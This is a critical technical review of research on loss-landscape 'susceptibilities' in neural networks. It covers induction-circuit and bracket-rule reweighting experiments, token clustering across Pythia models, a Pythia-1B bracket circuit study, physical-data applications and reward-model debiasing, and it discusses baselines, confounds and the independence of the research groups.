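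Wang and Murfet didn't run the obvious baseline, which is to apply the same four weights to the tokens that the written rule for induction patterns selects. The rule takes almost no compute to apply, whereas they estimate that the susceptibilities for this experiment took 7.7 billion forward passes, about 500 times the compute used to train the model. If the rule worked equally well, the susceptibilities would still have found the right tokens, but there would be no practical reason to use them here. A second useful control would reweight the same number of random tokens, to show how much any disturbance of this size affects the circuit.

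*Patterning in Practice* has a baseline of this sort in a very different setting, a 9-billion-parameter reward model that tends to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. One set of weights for the training pairs came from susceptibilities, and another came from the difference in length between the two answers in each pair.

| Accuracy | No reweighting | Susceptibility weights | Length weights |
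|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is shorter or plainer | 42.0% | 54.3% | 72.0% |
| Better answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 74.0% | 46.3% |
| Separate benchmark | 74.0% | 72.5% | 64.6% |

The length weights overcorrected, turning a bias toward long answers into a bias against them. *Patterning in Practice* presents this as a check on whether length alone explains the effect, not as a fair contest, because it is a single run and nobody tuned the strength of the length weights. Weaker length weights might have done better. The comparison shows that susceptibility weights can differ usefully from one crude rule, but it provides little evidence about the induction rule, which is much closer to what the susceptibilities pick out.

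### Removing one fin and growing another

Wang and Murfet also tested the spacing fin, the part of the token map where spacing tokens line up by the length of the run before them. They chose these changes to the training data by looking at the map, without using the pseudoinverse, so the tests can show whether the data shape the map but not whether susceptibilities can select the data.

To stunt the fin, they replaced every run of spaces in the training text with a single space, and every run of spaces ending in newlines with a single newline. They left tabs and carriage returns alone. In the retrained model's map of the original text, the tokens that used to form the fin had moved toward one end of the body and spread out. The retrained model's loss was slightly worse than the original model's on the original text, but almost the same on text without the long runs, so the damage seems mostly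 confined to the runs.

To grow a new fin, the researchers replaced each closing curly bracket in the training text, with probability one half, with a run of 1 to 50 closing curly brackets, then retrained the model. The retrained model's map has a fin of delimiters ordered by how many delimiters precede them. Its loss on the original text was nearly identical to the original model's. This test is stronger than the one that removed data, because removing data can break a structure in many ways, while a particular new structure is less likely to appear by accident.

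Wang and Murfet mapped the stunted model on the original text, but they mapped the delimiter model on its own modified text, which is full of long bracket runs. They don't show the original model's map of the modified text. If that map had a similar fin, the fin would come from the tokens on the map rather than the training.

The new fin also doesn't show whether the model counts. For a bracket that stood alone in the source, the probability that a run continues is about 98% after two brackets, 96% after 25 and 91% after 40. The right level of certainty therefore still changes steadily with the length of the run, so the order along the fin could reflect certainty rather than a count.

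### Choosing between two bracket algorithms

In another experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to control which of two algorithms a model learns, using a task from Li and colleagues (2025). A small transformer reads a string of up to 40 brackets and decides whether it is correctly nested. The training set has 100,000 correctly nested strings and 100,000 strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It leaves out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each but are not correctly nested.

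Two rules therefore fit the training data perfectly. Nested accepts only properly nested strings, and Equal-Count accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets. The strings left out of training distinguish the two rules, since Nested rejects them all and Equal-Count accepts them all. A model's accuracy on these strings is near 1 if it has learned Nested and near 0 if it has learned Equal-Count.

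The theory behind the intervention is Watanabe's result that, among solutions with equal loss, the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. The aim is to raise the LLC of the unwanted solution relative to the other. Wang and Murfet measured each training string's susceptibility at both solutions, with all the weights free to vary. This gives a matrix with two rows, χ^N for Nested and χ^EQ for Equal-Count. To favour Nested, the target is a change of −ε in the first row's observable and +ε in the second's. Write a and c for the sums of squares of the two rows and b for the sum of their products. The pseudoinverse then gives

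dh_opt = ε/(ac − b²) · [ (a + b)·χ^EQ − (b + c)·χ^N ].

Wang and Murfet simplify this to the gap χ^EQ − χ^N by assuming that the rows are orthogonal and equally long. Equal length is enough, because when a = c the formula becomes ε/(a − b) times the gap. The more alike the two solutions' responses are, the closer b is to a, and the larger the reweighting has to be.

Wang and Murfet scored 1,024 training strings at the three models closest to each rule, and looked at the strings whose susceptibilities differed most between the two groups. Strings with high susceptibility for Nested were mostly "almost nested", meaning a valid string followed by two extra closing brackets, such as "(())))". At the other extreme were correctly nested strings with no obvious pattern, so Wang and Murfet instead chose nearly as extreme strings that they could describe. These "almost equal" strings have two brackets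 too many of one type, and a running count that is below zero at least as often as above it. Both rules reject all strings of both types, so the labels favour neither rule.

They then generated thousands of new strings of each type and replaced some of the unequal strings in the training set with them. They trained 100 models on each version, combining ten seeds with ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | Change to the unequal strings | Mean accuracy on the left-out strings |
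|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | 36,600 removed, 36,600 almost-nested strings added | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | 67,100 removed, 76,000 almost-equal strings added | 0.497 |

All 100 models trained on Almost Nested learned Equal-Count. For the other two datasets, Wang and Murfet report mean accuracy rather than a count of models. If every model followed one rule exactly, the means would correspond to 31 Nested models out of 100 on the original data and about 50 on Almost Equal. Both shifts from the original data are in the predicted direction. The shift on Almost Equal is smaller, a little under three standard errors if the 100 models were independent. They are not quite independent because they share seeds and orderings.

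This is better evidence for the method than the induction result, because it isn't obvious in advance that strings both rules reject would favour either rule, or which one. But the interventions were crude. Almost-nested strings make up about 0.5% of randomly generated strings, but the interventions raised them to more than a third of the unequal ones. Wang and Murfet did not try replacing as many strings with some other rare type, which would have shown how easily the balance between the rules shifts for unrelated reasons.

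They did check the step in between, by estimating the LLCs of 15 of the original models on all three datasets. As predicted, Almost Nested raised the LLC of Nested models and hardly changed that of Equal-Count models. Almost Equal was predicted to raise the LLC of Equal-Count models, but it lowered the LLC of every model, most of all for Nested models. The relative gap still moved in favour of Nested, so the retraining result matched the prediction even though the predicted mechanism was wrong.

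Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for the linear approximation. Another possible cause is that they treat a susceptibility as the rate at which the LLC changes. The two can have opposite signs even for a very small tilt, as in the one-weight example.

### Gradient descent and the posterior

All of these predictions concern the posterior, but gradient descent trained the models. Wang and Murfet connect the two by assuming that training finds the solutions the posterior favours. They call this a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support, and count their own results as further evidence.

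The bracket task gives a reason to doubt that the match is close. If two solutions have equal loss, their posterior odds are n to the power of the difference in their LLCs, ignoring lower-order terms. With n = 200,000, a difference of 1 gives odds of 200,000 to 1, and a difference of 0.5 still gives about 450 to 1. Yet models trained on the original data split between the two rules. Either the two LLCs are almost equal, or training does not choose between solutions in these proportions.

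Training might instead settle on whichever rule it finds first. Almost-nested strings could then work by making Nested slower to learn, and the retrained models would look the same even if the posterior played no role. The induction experiment has a similar ambiguity. Its susceptibilities come from a trained model that already has the circuit, while the retrained models start from random weights. Weighting a token four times as heavily makes its gradient four times as large from the first step, which could make the circuit form faster whether or not training follows the posterior.

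## Larger models, finer token classes and other kinds of data

Nearly all the evidence about heads, token types and stages comes from one architecture, with 3 million weights, two layers and no MLP layers. The most detailed attempt to go beyond it is *Towards Spectroscopy*, in which Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights and six layers, each with an MLP. They also grouped tokens by their susceptibilities instead of relying on hand-written types.

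### Removing the uniform component

Gordon and colleagues drew 60,000 tokens from each of thirteen Pile subsets, 780,000 in all, and computed a vector of 32 susceptibilities for each token, one per component. They describe the components as attention heads, but Pythia-14M has only 24 heads. The count fits if the components also include the six MLP layers and the embedding and unembedding tables. Counting this way also matches the published totals for all five larger models in the study.

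The sampler uses the same tether strength as for the small model, γ = 300, but nβ is 3 instead of 30. The tether therefore outweighs the loss in every direction with a curvature below 100, rather than below 10 as in the small model.

The uniform component would dominate the distances between these vectors, and tokens would then group by how strongly all the components respond together. To prevent this, Gordon and colleagues standardised each column and then subtracted each row's mean from that row. In an invented example, one token has the values 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 on three components and another has −0.9, −1.1 and −1.0. The vectors are far apart, but after centring both are +0.1, −0.1 and 0. The centred values give the profile across components, meaning which of them respond more than the others.

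Centred values only compare components with one another, so the clusters can't show that any component expresses or suppresses a token.

### Clustering by conductance

To find groups, Gordon and colleagues linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours heavier links. They then looked for sets of tokens with many links inside and few leading out. The conductance of a set S measures this:

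Cond(S) = (weight of links leaving S) / min(vol(S), vol(rest)),

where the degree of a point is the total weight of its links, and vol is the sum of the degrees in a set. A low value means a well-separated set.

In an example with six points, links of weight 1 join every pair among points 1, 2 and 3 and every pair among points 4, 5 and 6, and one more link joins 3 to 4. Starting from point 1 and adding the others in order gives these values.

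| Set S | Weight leaving S | Smaller volume | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The minimum is at the first triangle, which is the group one would pick by eye.

The real procedure works the same way on the graph of 780,000 tokens:

1. Pick a random token as a seed and simulate a random walk from it that jumps back to the seed with probability 0.001 at each step.
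2. Rank the tokens that the walk reaches, typically about 10,000, by how much time it spends on them.
3. Go down the ranking and keep the initial stretch with the lowest conductance.
4. If that stretch contains more than 99% of the ranked tokens, the seed was in the dense main body, so discard them all. If it contains fewer than 20 tokens, discard only the seed. Otherwise, record a cluster.
5. Repeat with the tokens not yet visited, until less than 0.1% of them are left.

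This gave 510 clusters. Their average size is 976 tokens, so if they don't overlap they hold about 64% of the sample.

The 510 clusters shouldn't be taken as a count of the patterns the model knows, because the published procedure sets no upper limit on a cluster's conductance and its result depends partly on which seeds come up first. Gordon and colleagues say the clusters are robust to reasonable changes in the settings, though other settings could move their boundaries.

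### What the clusters separate

Many clusters divide the occurrences of a single token by use.

| Token | One cluster | A different cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Decimal point | End of a statement |
| Asterisk | Multiplication sign | Markdown emphasis |
| Opening parenthesis | Before a function's argument | Before a multiple-choice option |
| Dollar sign | Start of a LaTeX formula | End of a LaTeX formula |
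| "00" | Minutes in a time | Part of a hexadecimal number |

Other clusters group different tokens. One contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Another contains the letters h, u, y, o and w used as variables after a multiplication sign. Cluster sizes range from 60 tokens in a cluster of dashes to 7,071 in a cluster of prepositions.

Tokens from different clusters can also follow one another in the text. In HTML, there are separate clusters for the opening angle bracket, the tag's name, its attributes and the start of the closing tag. Gordon and colleagues call such sequences networks, because an earlier token is often the reason for a later one. They found these networks by inspection and did not measure how strong the links are.

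*Towards Spectroscopy* takes the separation between uses of a token as a sign of distinct computational mechanisms, but the separation alone doesn't establish this. Decimal points follow digits and sentence-ending full stops mostly follow words, so a model that looked only at the previous token might separate them too. It would be useful to compare the clusters with ones built from the last few tokens of context, or from the gradients of the per-token losses, as Michaud and colleagues did in 2023. *Towards Spectroscopy* discusses the gradient method but does not run it on the same tokens.

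The only baseline it runs is the Gaussian-noise version, with nβ set to zero. This produced 288 clusters with an average size of 567, which would hold only 21% of the tokens. The clusters were also less varied and did not separate opening from closing quotation marks. So the loss shapes the result, even with a strong tether. But more than half as many clusters still appear without the loss, so finding clusters is not in itself evidence for the theory of the posterior.

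### How interpretable the clusters are

Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the cluster labels, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They also examined 30 random clusters with longer context and checked how many of each cluster's tokens fit a single theme. In most of the 30, more than 90% did.

This check was small, and the raters knew what they were judging. A stricter check would have mixed in sets from the Gaussian baseline, or sets of neighbouring tokens from the main body, without telling the raters which were which. Choosing the clusters at random does protect against showing only the best examples.

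A second check uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. No sparse autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used ones for Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features in each of three layers. A feature matches a cluster if it is unusually active on the cluster's tokens, compared with the surrounding text, in at least 80% of the sampled contexts. By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) have a match.

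The matched features are usually active in less than 5% of contexts from other clusters. For instance, one feature is active on 93.3% of the sampled tokens in a cluster of opening parentheses after function names, and on 4.3% of tokens from other clusters.

However, the control clusters are chosen at random, and most contain no parentheses. A feature that responded to every opening parenthesis would therefore pass this control, and it could match both the function cluster and the multiple-choice cluster. The match rate shows that both methods pick out similar tokens, but it is weaker evidence that both separate different uses of the same token. Testing each feature on the other clusters with the same token would settle this.

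The half of the clusters that match no feature are not necessarily spurious. Each token belongs to at most one cluster, but several features are usually active on it at once, so a cluster may correspond to a combination of features rather than a single one. The features also come from a different model, and the 80% cutoff is arbitrary. Some unmatched clusters may still be artefacts of the sampling or the clustering. Comparing the random sample's theme scores for matched and unmatched clusters would help to distinguish artefacts from real patterns.

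### Up to 1.4 billion weights

Gordon and colleagues repeated the sampling on the same tokens in five larger Pythia models. They then tested whether the Pythia-14M clusters still hold together when the links between tokens come from a larger model's susceptibilities. In all five models, the clusters have conductances well below 1, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens.

That is evidence that the clusters are not peculiar to one small model. But random sets are a weak baseline, because a cluster made of a single token in near-identical contexts, such as the exponent 2 in generated algebra problems, would probably stay together under almost any measure of similarity.

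Clustering the larger models directly gave fewer clusters, not more.

| Weights in the model | Clusters found | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

Almost all of these clusters are interpretable, but most of the patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. A model with 1.4 billion weights surely distinguishes more kinds of text than one with 14 million, so the decline must come largely from the method. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder with more weights, that distances are noisier with more components, and that a larger model responds to more patterns, which may make its responses hard to tell apart. The counts also aren't strictly comparable, because nβ was 10 for the two largest models and 3 for the rest.

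All of these results come from fully trained models. *Towards Spectroscopy* predicts that a model's response to a pattern is near zero early in training and grows as structure forms, but its evidence comes from the earlier work on the small model. It doesn't analyse any earlier checkpoints, although Pythia's developers released 154 for each model. Compute is one obstacle, since a single run on the largest model could take up to five days on 40 GPUs.

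### A study of Pythia-1B over all of training

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) did use all 154 checkpoints, though to measure something else. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, they studied how Pythia-1B learns to predict the bracket that closes the most recent open one. They first identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLP layers, using only interventions such as deleting a component's output. They then measured the loss around each component separately.

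Their loss K(u) is the average divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of a model in which one component's weights have moved by u. For small u it is a parabola,

K(u) ≈ ½ · uᵀFu,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, contains the curvatures. For every component they calculated the sum of these curvatures, the first correction beyond the parabola and estimates of the local learning coefficient, and compared them with the effect of deleting the component.

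Ji and colleagues do not measure susceptibilities. They mention them only as related work, and their experiment does not use a tilt of the data. In the one-weight model, they measure the curvature a of one fixed loss, whereas a susceptibility also depends on how the curvature c of a probe loss differs from a.

Their results still bear on susceptibilities, because a shared trend again hides most of what distinguishes the components. Changes in a component's total curvature from one checkpoint to the next correlate with changes in its deletion effect, with a median correlation of 0.51. Pairing the curvature with the median deletion effect of all components instead gives almost the same value, 0.50. This shared trend resembles the uniform component, which suggests that any measure of this family needs some form of centring before it can identify a component's role.

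Ji and colleagues also modified the sampler. They found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the tether strong enough to prevent this, the sampled distribution hardly depended on the loss. So they restricted their samples to a region where the predictions stay nearly the same.

This poses a dilemma for the Pythia susceptibilities. The Gaussian baseline shows that the loss influenced the samples in Pythia-14M, but that may mean that the samples left the region where the model still behaves like the checkpoint. If so, the clusters partly describe how damaged versions of the model fail. Ji and colleagues tested learning coefficients and used different settings, so their result does not establish that this happened here. Recording how far the predictions move during the existing chains would show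 whether it did.

The study covers only one model and one synthetic task, and the correlation between geometry and deletion effects at the final checkpoint falls from 0.64 to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### Physical data

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock and colleagues study networks trained on physical data instead of language. Many physical datasets have a natural parameter, such as density or temperature, and changing it shifts the data distribution.

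Their first system is percolation. Each site of a 16 by 16 grid is occupied with probability h, and the dataset keeps only grids in which a path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. A transformer with 15 million weights learned to predict the sites in order from a mixture of grids with h between 0.35 and 0.6. The observable was the model's loss on grids with a given h, and the perturbation was a small change in h.

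The plain susceptibility mainly reflected how well the model fitted the whole range of h, and it shrank toward zero during training. Hitchcock and colleagues then kept only the losses on critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to exist, given the sites already seen. This version was positive throughout training and larger for small h. They concluded that sparse grids make it easier to learn about paths.

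They tested this by retraining on mixtures that favoured small or large h. The models that saw more sparse grids learned to generate connected paths sooner, as predicted. A prediction with only two possible outcomes can be right by chance, but the paper also tried simpler guides, including the loss, the size of its gradient and the overlap between two gradients. None indicated the same choice of data as clearly, although the overlap showed some similar structure. The experiments on induction tokens had no such comparison.

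The second system is a simulated granular material, in which identical particles fall and collide in a box. It has no natural parameter, so Hitchcock and colleagues introduced one with

q_h(x) ∝ q(x) · exp(h·ψ(x)),

where ψ(x) is the total collision force in state x. A positive h gives more weight to states with strong collisions. The susceptibility is then

χ = −Cov_w[ φ(w), Cov_x[ψ(x), ℓ(x, w)] ],

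where the inner covariance runs over the data and the outer one over weights from the local posterior. The observable φ was the loss when only the attention heads' weights vary, because in this network only the heads pass information between particles.

The susceptibility was positive early in training, then quickly became negative as the loss on colliding particles fell steeply. When all the weights were free to vary, the susceptibility stayed flat. Hitchcock and colleagues conclude that the heads changed from being poorly suited to collisions to being well suited to them.

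The timing could also come from the slope term at checkpoints that are not minima, which should be negative while the model is rapidly learning collisions. The sign would then reflect the speed of learning rather than the ability the model ends up with. A slope effect should fade once the collision loss levels off, while a lasting ability should keep the value negative.

### Results above 3 million weights

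*Patterning in Practice* is the largest application, on reward models with up to 27 billion weights. Its observables are the model's losses on the easy, normal and hard parts of a benchmark, rather than the losses of individual components, so it doesn't show what individual heads do. The researchers estimated susceptibilities at a trained reward model and then retrained it from Gemma 2 9B, a pretrained model from Google.

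Reweighting raised accuracy on the hard part by an average of 14.2 percentage points over five seeds, although the same benchmark was used to set the target. Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. This transfer is useful, but it suggests that the weights reflect the training data more than any one model's internal structure.

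The method did help diagnose a side effect. On safety prompts that the model should answer, accuracy in the easy part dropped by 44.1 points. The researchers traced the drop largely to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with an ablation.

| Question | Model with 3 million weights | Larger models and other data |
|---|---|---|
| Do components group into a known circuit? | Yes, the induction circuit in four seeds | No test yet against a circuit identified independently |
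| Do tokens group by use? | In selected cases, such as "to" and "/" | Yes in Pythia-14M, with fewer clusters up to 1.4 billion weights |
| Do the responses change with stages of training? | They change, in four seeds, but no blind test links the changes to the boundaries | Not tested in a language model; one sign change in the granular simulator |
| Does reweighting work as predicted? | Yes for induction heads | Yes for reward-model accuracy and for percolation, without a measure of internal structure |

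No published study appears to follow susceptibilities through the pretraining of a language model with more than 3 million weights. Ji and colleagues found a 26-component bracket circuit in Pythia-1B without using loss geometry, which makes it easier to test susceptibilities in a larger model. One could calculate them for all 144 of the model's components on bracket tokens, both during training and at the end, and see whether those 26 stand out.

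### One research group

Daniel Murfet is an author of every paper described here that computes susceptibilities for a language model's components. He led research at Timaeus, where most of his co-authors on those papers also worked. Several of them, including Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, have since helped found Resolution, a non-profit for AI alignment research that also includes researchers from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute. *Patterning in Practice* comes from Resolution, so it is not independent of the earlier papers.

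The study of physical data is more independent, as it came from researchers at the University of Melbourne, Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. But its first author, Rohan Hitchcock, had earlier written the sampler benchmark with Hoogland and has since joined Resolution. Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, are the clearest outside group, but they did not compute susceptibilities.

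*Towards Spectroscopy* passed peer review at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Reviewers rarely rerun experiments, though, and no outside group appears to have published a replication of the induction result. The small model is the natural place to start a replication because it takes little compute to train.
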